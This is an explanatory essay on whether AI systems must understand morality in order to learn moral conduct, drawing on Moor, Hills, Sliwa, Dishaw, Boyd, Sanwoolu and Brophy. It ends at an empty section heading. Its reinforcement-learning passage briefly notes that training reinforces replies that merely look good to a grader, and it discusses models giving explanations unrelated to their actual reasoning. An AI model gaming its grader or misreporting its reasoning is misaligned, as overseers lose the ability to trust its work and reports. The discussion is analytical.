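# Whether Machines Must Understand Morality to Be Taught Moral Behaviour

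## The question and where it comes from

Researchers in machine ethics, a field shared by philosophy and computer science, try to get machines to behave in morally acceptable ways. One long-running dispute in the field is about what a machine must understand before it can learn such behaviour. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that nobody can reliably teach a system right and wrong unless it understands why acts are right or wrong. Others hold that a system only needs to imitate good conduct well enough. The dispute predates today's AI systems, but researchers can now use those systems to test parts of it.

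An invented case illustrates the question. A care robot looks after elderly people in their homes and messages the family whenever a patient falls. In two years it has never missed a fall or raised a false alarm. Then it starts caring for a woman who slips in her kitchen, gets up with a bruised wrist, and asks it not to tell her children. After her last fall, they took away her keys and began pressing her to sell her flat. She is lucid and happy to let a nurse look at her wrist.

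What the robot ought to do depends on why reporting falls was right in the earlier homes. The facts that make an act right or wrong are its grounds. A report gets help to someone who may be hurt, the earlier patients had agreed to it, and their families were sharing the work of care and had some claim to know. These grounds all favoured reporting in the earlier homes, but in this flat they conflict. A robot in which a fall triggers a message will send the message. A robot patched to obey requests for silence will keep quiet, both for this woman and for the next patient, who has hit his head and is slurring his words. Reasonable people could disagree about what the woman's robot should do, but neither robot's response depends on the grounds they would disagree about.

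Three claims about such a machine are easily confused. The reliability claim is that the robot will dependably act rightly, in this flat and in others that nobody foresaw, only if it has moral understanding, meaning a grasp of why an act is right or wrong that it can use on new cases. The philosopher Alison Hills has worked out this idea of moral understanding in detail. The teachability claim is that without such a grasp the robot cannot learn right conduct from anyone, because it cannot learn from a correction such as "you should have kept that to yourself" if it cannot see what made the act wrong. The credit claim is that a robot that does the right thing deserves praise only if it acted for the reasons that made the act right.

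A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A smoke alarm can be reliable without deserving praise, so a philosopher who argues that moral credit requires understanding has not shown that reliability does. Someone else may think that reliable conduct requires understanding but that systems acquire it during training, in which case the teachability claim is false. Reliability and teachability are the main subjects here because a developer has to take some position on them before putting a robot in someone's home. Credit is discussed mostly where writers use an argument about praise to support a conclusion about conduct.

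The question is whether the machine must understand morality, not whether its teachers must. Trainers with excellent judgment about when to keep a confidence could still produce a robot that keeps confidences only by reflex, and trainers who cannot put their reasons into words might produce something better by choosing good examples.

### Ethical machines before language models

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, divided ethical agents into four kinds, a classification that many later writers have used. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) begins with ethical impact agents, machines whose actions have good or bad effects whether or not anyone intended them. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys that reduced the need to exploit children as riders in Qatar. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built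 into their design, usually for safety or security. For example, an aircraft's warning device alerts the pilot when the ground is near, and a cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right sum. Explicit ethical agents can identify the ethical information in a variety of situations, decide what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can do this too, and they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

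The fall-reporting robot is an implicit ethical agent, and the woman's request seems to call for an explicit one. Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents, because full agency was too ambitious a goal and implicit agency too modest. Moor hoped for robots that would act ethically "on the basis of a moral understanding", but did not tie this understanding to consciousness. A chess program plays well without any awareness of what it is doing, because it gets the right information and processes it properly, and Moor saw no reason why ethics should be different. Semler's *Moral Agents Unlike Us* likewise considers hypothetical artificial agents that act from morality but have no conscious experience.

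Moor (2007) set out an earlier version of the classification in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, adding that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree. This brief remark matters to the teachability claim. If a reflex can gradually become a judgement, a system might come to understand morality little by little as it learns, and it would not need to reach a threshold of understanding before teaching could begin.

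Moor's scheme classifies finished machines and leaves open how to build them. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divides the possible methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. A top-down system starts from rules or a moral theory written in by its designers and works out what they imply for each case. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, with three laws imprinted in their brains, are the familiar example. A bottom-up system learns from cases, rewards or something like a childhood, and nobody writes down the rule it ends up following. Hybrid systems combine the two approaches.

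Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argue in *Why Machine Ethics?* that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and that a machine could never finish adding up the endless consequences of an act. They also argue that a system bound by constraints will behave inoffensively only in the kinds of situations its designers predicted. They suggest that a developmental approach, modelled on how children acquire a sense of morality, might be the most practicable, but note that the same process produces many unreliable people.

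Their example of an automated decision going wrong happened to Colin Allen, who drove from Texas to California and did not try to use a particular credit card until he was close to the Pacific coast. The company's computer registered a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home, with no purchases along the way, and flagged the account as suspicious. Allen rang the company and explained, and a human agent removed the flag. The computer's pattern presumably works well for most stolen cards, but the agent could take in an explanation of why this case was different.

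Allen and colleagues deliberately put off the question of whether a machine could be genuinely ethical, and aimed instead to engineer machines that act as if they were moral agents. Wallach and Allen later pursued a similar aim under the name "functional morality", according to a review of their book *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) doubts that machines will get much further than functional morality, and thinks even that is feasible only in restricted areas of public morality, where less depends on noticing which features of a situation matter.

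Others reject both methods. *Do androids dream of being good people?* calls the top-down and bottom-up approaches programmed and learned ethics. It argues that people can teach ethics to machines if ethics is merely following a code of conduct, but that neither programming nor imitation will be enough if ethics is more than following a code or imitating what others do. The paper takes the second view of ethics. It also argues that learning from cases does not avoid moral theory, because somebody has to judge which behaviour was appropriate and reward it, and a moral theory is at least implicit in that judgement.

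### How a language model learns

For most of this history the argument was speculative, because no machine could take in a situation like the one in the kitchen. Moor called the lack of common-sense knowledge probably the most serious objection to the project. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar recalls that until around mid-2022, expecting any moral competence from an AI system was fanciful, and machine ethics as a technical field looked mostly like a waste of time. The systems had nothing like the perception that even rudimentary moral skill requires. Instruction-tuning, the further training that turned text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT, changed Lazar's mind.

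A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable values, often many billions of them. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of mostly human writing. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the values to make that token more probable. This reduces the sum of −log *p*(next token | preceding text), where a token the model gave a probability of 0.001 adds far more than one it gave 0.9.

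That formula doesn't refer to morality. But the writing includes nursing handbooks, novels about interfering children and long forum disputes over who had a right to be told, and a model that predicts such text well must capture a lot about what people treat as a reason. The writing also includes cruelty and bad arguments, and pretraining rewards the model for predicting those too.

Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller set of material that developers choose in order to shape behaviour. Often this material consists of requests paired with good replies, and training on them makes the good replies more probable. Developers can show the model a thousand conversations in which an assistant rightly keeps or breaks a confidence, with or without the reasons for each decision. They can also train the model on a constitution or model spec, which is a written account of how it should behave and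 may include the reasons.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several replies, or several attempts at a task, and each gets a score, so nobody has to write a good reply in advance. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Scores may come from people, from a second model trained to predict what people prefer, or from an AI grader that checks replies against a constitution. Because training depends on the score, it also reinforces replies that scored well only because they looked good to the grader.

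The old division between top-down and bottom-up approaches fits these systems awkwardly. Their learning is bottom-up because no programmer writes the resulting rules into code. But a developer can give the model a principle and the reasons for it in plain English, which is close to what top-down designers wanted to do and could not.

Whatever mixture of training a system gets, it will meet cases that the training did not cover. The training distribution is the range of cases a system learned from, in the proportions in which they occurred, and a case unlike them is out of distribution. For the care robot, a fall followed by a plea for silence is out of distribution. Many rules fit the robot's record up to that point. "Report every fall", "report falls to whoever can help" and "report what the patient would want reported" might all have led to the same message in every earlier home, so two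 years of perfect service cannot show which of them the robot has in effect learned.

Lazar calls this kind of generalization the Achilles heel of machine learning. He expects it to matter more as AI systems become more capable and general, because they will face more situations unlike their training. A defender of the reliability claim will say that a grasp of the reasons would carry over to the new flat. An opponent can reply that training on enough varied examples might carry over too, and that few situations are wholly new to a model trained on so much text.

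Researchers can test some of this with language models. They can describe the kitchen in a paragraph, ask the model what the robot should do, and then change one fact at a time, so that the bruise becomes a broken hip, the patient is confused, or no nurse is available. They can also train one copy of a model on conduct and another on reasons, then compare how the two behave in cases neither was trained on.

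### Performance and competence

Such tests need to separate whether an answer is right from how the system reached it. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which a group from Google DeepMind and several universities published in *Nature* in 2026, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs through any process, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

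Suppose two robots both call the nurse without involving the children. The first robot's decision depends on the minor injury, the clear refusal and the nurse being within reach, and would change if those facts changed. The second robot's decision depends on the word "please", which nearly always came before compliance in its training. They act identically in the kitchen, so a test consisting only of this case would give both full marks. Asking them to explain their decisions may not distinguish them either, since a model can imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which the *Nature* paper calls the facsimile problem.

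Not everyone uses the words this way. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. By that definition, the robot that responds to "please" might count as competent, at least for a while. Lazar divides competence into the ability to recognise and understand reasons and the disposition to act on them, and someone may have either without the other. From here on, "competence" has the stricter *Nature* meaning.

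The paper argues that competence matters partly because it helps predict moral behaviour. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, quotes the paper as stating that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". This is weaker than the reliability claim, because competence could be the best evidence of reliable conduct without being necessary for it, just as a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, though some people can drive without one.

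## What moral understanding is

Whether the care robot needs moral understanding depends on how much the term covers. If understanding what is wrong with breaking a confidence requires having suffered it, then presumably no robot understands it yet. But a language model may already have some moral understanding if that consists in giving the right answers to a certain range of questions. Philosophers, mostly with human beings in mind, disagree about what moral understanding is, and their definitions would lead a developer to teach and test a machine differently.

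### Hills's six abilities

*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) gives the most exact definition. Let *p* be a moral verdict and *q* the ground that makes it true. People understand why *p* when they judge that *p*, judge that *q* is the reason, and have six abilities that they can exercise successfully in the right sort of circumstances. Some of these abilities concern *p* and *q*, and others concern a similar but different verdict and ground, *p*′ and *q*′. The verdict must be true, because nobody can understand why an act is wrong if it is permissible.

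Suppose, for the sake of an example, that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of theft. Tom, a first-year student, hands in an essay that he copied from a stranger's blog. His tutor tells him that this was wrong because it was theft, and he believes her. By Hills's definition, he understands why it was wrong only if he can do all of the following:

1. *Follow someone else's explanation.* The tutor says that the blogger did the work and Tom took the credit. Tom sees why it makes no difference that the blogger still has the text.
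2. *Explain it in his own words.* Tom tells his flatmate, "She did the thinking and I nearly got the mark."
3. *Draw the verdict from the reason.* Tom hears only that a student took a blogger's work and passed it off as his own, and concludes that this was probably wrong.
4. *Draw the verdict in a similar case.* Tom hears that an engineer put her own name on a technician's design. Nobody copied a sentence, but he concludes that the engineer acted wrongly.
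5. *Supply the reason for a given verdict.* The tutor says that handing in the essay was wrong and asks why. Tom mentions the blogger's work, and doesn't mention the software that might have caught him.
6. *Supply the reason in a similar case.* Tom hears that the engineer acted wrongly, and works out that the technician lost the credit for the design.

Hills thinks each of the six abilities is necessary for moral understanding and suspects that together they may be sufficient, according to the philosopher Paulina Sliwa's reply to Hills, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017).

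New cases do most to separate Tom from a student who has memorised the sentence "plagiarism is theft". Suppose another student pays a graduate to write his essay, and the graduate is happy with the deal. Nobody has stolen anything, because the writer agreed to give up the credit, but the student still deceives the tutor who marks the essay. Someone who answers "theft" here has learned a label without grasping what made it fit the first case. (The example also suggests that theft was never the whole of what was wrong with Tom's essay.)

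Hills uses another case, which Sliwa discusses at length, to distinguish understanding why something is wrong from merely knowing why. Mary has thought hard about vegetarianism, and she tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her. If Mary is right, Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong and why. But she has no idea what to conclude about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions. Hills concludes that the two women are in different mental states, because Eleanor accepts the reason without grasping it as Mary does.

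### Understanding as more knowledge

Sliwa agrees that Mary understands more than Eleanor, but thinks this is simply because Mary knows more. Mary has researched crowded stalls, poor diets and the fear that animals feel on the way to slaughter. She can distinguish these as possible forms of cruelty in farming, and she knows which of them happen. Eleanor knows only that something of this sort happens. Sliwa holds that a person understands why an act is wrong when they know enough about why it is wrong.

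Sliwa measures how much a person knows roughly by how finely they can distinguish the ways the world might be, and how many of those they can rule out. Counting facts wouldn't work well, since someone who learns that it was a dark and stormy night might have learned one fact or three. Suppose a doctor says that a friend died of small cell lung cancer. A listener with no medical training can rule out a car crash and a heart attack. A second doctor can also rule out large cell lung cancer, which the first listener has never heard of. The second doctor learns more, although both listeners believe the same sentence.

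Hills also argues that people can understand why something is true without knowing why it is true. For example, a pupil luckily gets the one accurate copy in a batch of bad history textbooks, reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths, and concludes that Stalin was evil. Hills thinks the luck prevents the pupil from knowing why Stalin was evil, but not from understanding why. Sliwa replies that the pupil has used a capacity for understanding without achieving understanding this time. Similarly, someone looking at an apple-shaped box with a real apple hidden inside uses their eyesight but doesn't see the apple. Sliwa adds that it sounds contradictory to say that someone understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't know why. The disagreement matters little for this report, because the pupil will judge the next dictator equally well whoever is right.

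The capacity for moral understanding matters more for machines. Sliwa identifies it with the ability to know right from wrong, that is, to gain moral knowledge when the relevant evidence is available. Colour vision is similarly the ability to learn the colours of things by looking. People can gain moral knowledge through reasoning, perception, imagination or emotional response, and someone who is weak in one may make up for it with another.

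Sliwa therefore denies that people need Hills's abilities to understand. Her example is Julie, who is honest and kind and always does the right thing because she responds to the features that make it right. When people ask her to explain, she shrugs and says it would be unkind not to help. Sliwa credits her with deep moral understanding. One objection is that nobody could go to Julie for moral advice. Sliwa answers by imagining a friend who dreads meeting a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion. Julie doesn't say what to do, but she asks who else will be there and how these rows usually go, and her questions lead the friend to a good solution. A defender of Hills could reply that someone who asks such helpful questions must be able to explain a good deal, even if she rarely does.

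Sliwa also objects that Hills leaves out first-hand experience. George Orwell watched guards in Burma lead a prisoner to the gallows. The man stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell wrote that he had not realised until then what it means to kill a healthy, conscious person. Sliwa points out that Orwell did not reason his way to this insight. Working in a hostile office may likewise help a woman notice harassment that others miss, without making her any better at arguing about it. Experience shows people the grounds in detail, as looking at a patch of red shows its precise shade. Some grounds are facts about what an act is like for its victim, which people may not fully appreciate unless they have been through something similar.

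Orwell's case seems weaker than Julie's as an objection to Hills. The puddle made Orwell see a reason he had overlooked, but he then explained it in his own words to readers who had never seen a hanging. Experience could be a way of acquiring the abilities Hills describes as well as an alternative to them. According to *Idealization in Moral Understanding*, Sliwa's broader account allows a gut feeling that an act is wrong to count as moral understanding. But someone with such a feeling does not seem to grasp *why* the act is wrong unless the feeling brings some awareness of the reasons.

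### How a fact bears on what to do

Hills and Sliwa both treat moral understanding as understanding why a verdict is true. Dishaw (2024) argues in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that this omits something central, namely understanding how a fact bears on what to do.

Dishaw imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and then raise its price. The manager can explain that this would be wrong because nobody could justify it to the patients who would have to go without. But he sees no reason to justify himself to anyone, and concludes that he should raise the price. He could probably pass all six of Hills's tests about price gouging.

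Some people will blame the manager's greed and say that his understanding is fine. Dishaw responds with a second manager, who concludes that he should leave the price alone but gives in to temptation, which is a failure of motivation. The first manager never reaches that conclusion, so Dishaw thinks the man's reasoning has gone wrong as well as his motives. This may not persuade everyone, since the first manager could say that he sees exactly how wrongness bears on what a decent person should do but doesn't want to be one.

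Dishaw also argues that people can have moral understanding and still reach the wrong verdict. Anna, a journalist, is about to leave for a war zone and has to decide how much to tell her parents. She weighs the sleepless nights the truth would give them against the lies she would have to tell, and decides to lie. If this is a mistake, she cannot understand why lying is right, because it isn't. Similarly, nobody can understand why Brazil won the 1986 World Cup, because Argentina won it. Nor does Anna understand why she should tell the truth, because she doesn't believe she should. But she has noticed the facts that matter and correctly treated each one as a reason for or against lying.

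One reply is that Anna at least understands why lying to her parents is wrong in one respect. Dishaw answers with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France torn between joining the Resistance and staying with his grieving mother. The student might have no beliefs about what is wrong in one respect, or only false ones, such as that leaving would make him a bad son. He would still be sensitive to his mother's needs and his comrades' sacrifices, and Dishaw thinks this sensitivity is itself a form of moral understanding.

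Dishaw offers some minimum conditions for understanding how a fact bears on what to do. The fact must be true, and the person must be aware of it, think it matters, and be disposed to use it correctly when deliberating. The person does not need a theory of why it matters. Someone who has promised to help a friend move on Sunday can see how the promise bears on whether to stay in bed without being able to explain why promises are binding.

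This account fits the case of the woman who fell in her kitchen. Two sensible nurses might disagree about whether to ring her children and still both understand her situation well, because both see that her clear refusal is a reason not to ring them and that a hidden injury would be a reason to ring. But if Anna has good moral understanding and still chooses wrongly, then such understanding at most makes right conduct more likely.

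### Whether telling is enough

Philosophers have argued about whether people can acquire moral understanding by being told things, and the answer affects what a teacher can achieve by explaining. The debate grew out of a puzzle about moral testimony, one person's word on a moral matter. Few people would object to someone asking a friend whether animals can suffer and believing the answer, but many philosophers find it odd to ask the friend whether eating meat is wrong and simply adopt her view, even when she is right.

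Hills explains the oddity by arguing that testimony can give people moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding. Understanding, like knowing how to swim, consists of abilities that people develop through practice. Hills and Boyd both call this command over a verdict and its reasons "cognitive control". Hills allows that some people should defer to others for now, because their own moral judgement is too poor to rely on.

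The philosopher Stephen Grimm, whom Sliwa quotes, thinks that telling someone more would not help. A pupil can accept on trust that a mathematical proof depends on one element being divisible by another, and accept every further explanation of why that matters, yet still fail to see how the theorem follows.

Sliwa thinks arguments like Grimm's overestimate how easily people pass on knowledge. A person who has never thought about disability can accept that a remark was "ableist" and learn only that it was bad in some way. Speakers can also lack the words they need, as victims of stalking did before the term entered common use in the early 1990s. But telling can be enough when the hearer has the right background and the speaker has the words. After several weeks of conversations with Mary, for example, Eleanor could come to understand why eating meat is wrong.

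Sliwa supports this with two cases. Yasmin half-remembers a documentary about cruel farms and works out for herself that eating meat is wrong, but she knows too little to understand why. Samir has doubts about his best friend's new boyfriend and sees all the reasons for and against sharing them. He cannot decide which reasons are stronger until someone whose judgement he trusts tells him. Sliwa thinks Samir understands why he should speak up, even though someone else weighed the reasons for him.

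Boyd (2019), in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, takes a position between Hills and Sliwa. Boyd agrees with Hills that understanding requires some cognitive control and a grasp of how a verdict depends on its reasons. But Boyd thinks testimony can supply understanding when the hearer already grasps a closely related case and can fit the new information into that existing structure. Boyd calls such testimony cooperative, because the earlier thinking of both speaker and hearer helps to explain and justify the hearer's new understanding. Testimony is predominantly deferential when the hearer contributes very little.

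In one of Boyd's examples, Sarah knows she shouldn't hit her sister, because it hurts. She has never applied this to her brother, and she hits him to get a toy. Her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong, and Sarah understands why. In another example, Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures but orders cuttlefish in a restaurant. His sister tells him he shouldn't, because cuttlefish are very intelligent.

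Boyd says that Sarah's new understanding rests on her mother's word, because she would lose it if she stopped trusting her mother. This is doubtful, since Sarah could look at her crying brother and see for herself. Sascha does have to take his sister's word, but only for a fact about cuttlefish, and he already had the moral part. Both examples show that a short remark can extend moral understanding to a new case, but they give less support to the idea that a remark can provide the first piece of it. Boyd accepts a limit of this kind, saying that Sarah's reasons for not hitting her sister are too remote for her mother's word alone to make her understand why it is wrong to lie to her brother.

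Hills and Sliwa are closer on this point than they first appear. Sliwa concludes that testimony builds on moral understanding people already have and cannot create it from nothing. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation*, distinguishes transmission, in which the learner takes the teacher's word and gains second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives the learner first-hand knowledge. Hills's position therefore allows teachers a large role, provided they aim to give learners more than belief.

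The accounts imply different lessons for Tom. On Hills's account, the tutor should follow an explanation by asking Tom about the engineer and the paid essay and correcting his answers. Sliwa's account favours much fuller explanations, with some first-hand experience where words are not enough. A tutor who followed Boyd would begin by finding out what Tom already grasps, perhaps by asking how he would feel if a bandmate claimed one of his songs. Dishaw's work suggests showing Tom how people use the reason in real decisions, since he could explain why plagiarism is wrong and still give this no weight the night before a deadline.

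Fine-tuning a language model on explanations is a little different from telling it those explanations, because the training works by making the explanatory text more probable. The model might end up with something like Eleanor's one sentence or something like Mary's abilities, and a developer would need to test it on new cases to find out which.

### How much, and of what

On all of these accounts, understanding comes in degrees. For Hills, one person's abilities may extend only to cases that closely resemble the first, while another's extend to distant ones. For Sliwa, the more people know, the better they understand. How much they must know to count as understanding depends on the standard of comparison. A layperson can say at a dinner party that they understand why smoking causes lung cancer, but might hesitate to say so at a convention of lung specialists.

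Hills cites the philosopher Karen Jones's case of Peter, who has partial understanding. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and can pick out blatant examples. When women explain to him why a subtler remark is sexist, he can sometimes see it, but he is bad at judging the next subtle remark on his own. In Hills's terms, Peter is somewhat able to follow an explanation but much less able to reach the verdict in a similar case.

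Understanding also varies by topic. Sliwa mentions philosophers who reason superbly about equality but fail to notice gender inequality around them. Someone can understand promises well but animal welfare badly. Similarly, a care robot might handle confidences well when patients are lucid but badly when they have early dementia.

The question of whether a machine understands morality is therefore too vague. A useful answer would state which topics it understands, how well it handles unfamiliar cases, and whether it is being compared with another robot or an experienced nurse. The reliability claim needs the same detail. A robot that reminds patients to take their tablets may need very little moral understanding to behave well, but one that decides whom to tell about a fall may need a lot.

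### What the abilities leave over

Some of Hills's six abilities look like pure behaviour. An examiner can give Tom a reason and ask for the verdict, or give him a verdict and ask for the reason, and mark his answers. The examiner can test a language model in the same way. Whether Tom has followed an explanation is harder to observe, because he may only nod. To find out, the examiner has to ask him to use the explanation, which tests one of the other abilities.

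Whether an explanation is in one's own words depends partly on where the words came from. This raises the facsimile problem, since a model's answer could look original but be a light rewording of an explanation in its training text. Drawing a verdict *from* a reason requires the verdict to depend on that reason. One correct answer cannot show this dependence, as with the robot that responded to the word "please". Answers to many varied cases can show it up to a point, for instance if the model stops calling the essay stolen once the writer has agreed to sell it. But an ability extends to untested cases, so a finite set of answers is only evidence of it.

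Suppose a system showed all six abilities, on every topic and in every variation anyone could think of. Hills's definition would still require it to *judge* that plagiarism is wrong, and people disagree about whether judging is anything more than being disposed to answer and act in these ways. Sliwa would ask whether the system has knowledge it can access from its own point of view and use to guide its actions. Boyd would ask whether it represents the connection between the verdict and the reasons, and Dishaw whether the reasons carry weight when it decides what to do. These differences could affect what the system does in a case nobody has tried, so they matter to the reliability claim. The system might also lack any sense of what it is like to have one's work stolen. If this never affected its behaviour, it could matter to the credit claim but not to the reliability claim.

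## Whether right conduct is possible without understanding

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price because cheating would drive customers away. Kant thought that this man does what duty requires, but that his honesty has no moral worth, meaning the credit an agent deserves for a right act. It would have moral worth only if he were honest because honesty is his duty.

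In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong because it robs Jim's owner. When men come looking for runaway slaves, Huck keeps them away from the raft by letting them think his father is on board with smallpox. Philosophers call this inverse akrasia, which *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes as doing the right thing for the right reasons despite judging it to be wrong.

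Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, uses Huck to argue that people can deserve credit for a right act without believing that it is right. According to a study guide from Oxford University Press, Arpaly considers two views of Huck, either as a bad boy who does something good by accident or as a good boy with imperfect moral knowledge. Arpaly prefers the second view. Metapsychology's review of *Unprincipled Virtue* explains that, on this view, Huck is praiseworthy because he responds to moral reasons, whatever he says he believes. He acts as he does because he has come to see Jim as a person and a friend.

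Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, sets a stricter test, on which an act has moral worth only if the agent wants to do what is right and knows that the act is right. Huck, taken at his word, fails this test. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe this as a general division in the field between those who think a worthy agent acts because the act is right and those who think it is enough to act on the features that make it right.

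Neither side's answer would show who behaves reliably. In a small town where word gets around, the shopkeeper might be honest for forty years, then overcharge the first tourist who is sure never to come back. Huck deserves more credit, but he might well hand over a runaway he had never met, because he would have no friendship to set against his beliefs. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) help explain why questions of moral worth and reliability get mixed up. When philosophers say that a worthy act is no accident, they may mean that it was no accident that this motive produced a right act, or that it was no accident that this agent did the right thing. Only the second resembles reliability, and the notes leave open whether it bears on moral worth.

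Huck is also a weaker example of right conduct without understanding than he seems. By Hills's definition, he doesn't understand why he should help Jim, because he doesn't think he should. But he treats Jim's friendship and hopes as reasons to help, and Dishaw could call that moral understanding. Huck's story therefore suggests that people can act well without correct moral beliefs, but not that they can do so without any sensitivity to moral grounds. The shopkeeper is a better example because no moral ground moves him. He is honest only while honesty is profitable, and anyone who wants a machine to behave well without being moved by moral grounds has to know when whatever does drive it would stop producing good conduct.

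### Functional morality

Wallach and Allen distinguish operational morality, where the designers settle every moral question in advance, from functional morality, where the machine can assess some moral features of its situation and act on them. Sison and Redín's *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (2021) discusses a defence of such machines by the philosophers Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan, who use Moor's cash machine as an example of the operational kind. The cash machine's behaviour is consistent with honesty but not motivated by it.

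Sison and Redín think that calling such a machine ethical is a mistake, like a child calling a doll good, because the machine is merely reliable. They say much the same of more sophisticated machines, which still follow an algorithm towards a goal that somebody else chose. This is a serious objection to giving machines moral credit, but it is an odd objection to functional morality, because many defenders of functional morality want a machine that is merely reliable.

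Graff defines a functionally moral system as one that is not a full moral agent but does the right thing reliably enough in a certain range of situations. Doing the right thing means choosing any morally acceptable option, so the definition allows for hard cases that have several. The system is strong if its range is very wide, perhaps covering everything that a full moral agent could do well. It is weak if its range is narrow, such as sharing out medical resources in one hospital. The narrower the range, the closer a weak system comes to a device like a thermostat, which nobody would call moral.

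Graff says that a sufficiently reliable system must do the right thing in a range of situations that have not come up, as well as in those that have. A good record is not enough, because the system's non-moral programming may only have happened to agree with morality so far, as the shopkeeper's interests did.

Suppose a care robot has handled *n* falls, each with the same independent chance *p* of going wrong. The chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 3,000 falls and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 5%, so a perfect record would be good evidence that the true error rate is below one in a thousand. But this calculation assumes that the next fall comes from the same mix of cases as the previous 3,000, so it gives no assurance about out-of-distribution cases.

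A good record therefore supports trust in a weak system much better than in a strong one, provided that the system's surroundings stay the same. Graff is more cautious and would not rely on a system that learned purely from examples, even in a narrow domain, because nobody can be sure how it will apply them to new cases. For strong systems, Graff wants signs that the right choices come from reliable capacities, such as the ability to cite appropriate reasons. Graff's definition leaves open whether those capacities must include understanding or whether some other kind of information processing could serve the same function.

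### Constraint without moral agency

The philosopher Sanwoolu (2025) argues that developers can align AI systems with Kant's ethics although no AI system is a moral agent in Kant's sense. Kant's moral agents are free and give themselves the moral law, and Sanwoolu accepts that neither is true of machines. But a child who copies her parents' truthfulness, or obeys an order not to lie, does what honesty requires before she grasps the principle. People also judge whether a sniffer dog has done its job, but they don't blame it morally when it misses the drugs. Sanwoolu concludes that developers can keep AI systems "morally constrained" without holding them morally accountable.

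Sanwoolu proposes Kant's formula of universal law as the constraint. It requires people to act only on a maxim (roughly, the policy behind an act) that they could will everyone to follow. Critics object that the formula tests maxims but doesn't specify which facts they should include. Suppose someone has promised Toby $5,000 under duress. The maxim "I ought always to keep my promises" leaves out the duress, while "breaking promises made under duress is acceptable" includes it and, Sanwoolu thinks, passes the test. People use practical judgement to revise the maxim. Sanwoolu suggests that language models have a functional equivalent in self-attention, which adjusts how much each word in a text affects the processing of the others.

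Much depends on that suggestion, which is very general. Self-attention works in the same way on recipes and on moral dilemmas, and whether it picks out the morally relevant words depends on training. Sanwoolu's own trial is not encouraging. In 2024 she told Gemini, Google's model, that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to apply Kant's test. Gemini followed the procedure but concluded that Harry's maxim could not be universal and that a Kantian would consider his action unethical. It did not suggest that Harry might be unable to afford a better oven until she asked for other possible maxims.

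Better models will make fewer mistakes of this sort. But a model that reliably put the right facts into its maxims, in cases nobody had prepared it for, would be using several of the abilities in Hills's definition. Sanwoolu makes a good case that right conduct does not require moral agency, but a much weaker one that it does not require understanding.

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, drops understanding explicitly. Brophy assumes that language models have no moral understanding, consciousness or human-like intentions, and asks when people could still responsibly let them act in morally significant roles. The answer is that a system must behave reliably enough to stand in for a human moral agent, and Brophy breaks this down into ten criteria:

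| Criterion | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Act in line with widely accepted moral principles |
| Context sensitivity | Pick out the morally relevant details of a situation and respond to them |
| Normative integrity | Keep to a coherent set of values and resist biases in its data |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable disagreement and the limits of its knowledge |
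| Systemic resilience | Go on behaving well under attack, strange inputs or stress |
| Trustworthiness | Justify people's reliance through its performance on the other criteria |
| Corrigibility | Change its behaviour in response to correction |
| Partial transparency | Give people useful, if incomplete, insight into its decisions |
| Functional autonomy | Do morally significant tasks without constant supervision |
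| Moral imagination | Find sound responses to new dilemmas and criticise flawed norms |

Brophy expects critics to call this "moral fakery", like an actor playing a virtuous person, and accepts the comparison as long as the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. People also often make up reasons after the fact, and companies are already using such systems, so requiring real comprehension would leave regulators with no usable standard.

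Brophy extends this tolerance to explanations. A model's account of its decision may have little to do with how it reached it, but Brophy counts the account as legitimate if it is coherent and ethically well reasoned, and calls it "sound confabulation". Such an explanation may help a person decide whether to accept the decision, but it is a poor guide to what the model will decide next, because the considerations it mentions may not be the ones that led to the decision.

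The criteria are also more demanding than the word "functional" suggests. Brophy uses Huck to illustrate moral imagination. A model trained on texts from the slave-owning South might condemn him for helping Jim, and Brophy wants a model that would approve despite its training. A system that could do this, and could pick out the morally relevant details of unfamiliar situations, would have much of what Hills means by understanding, except perhaps the inner act of judging. The criteria may therefore describe the outward signs of moral understanding rather than an alternative to it. Brophy calls them aspirational and admits that many are hard to measure.

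### Giving the machine less to decide

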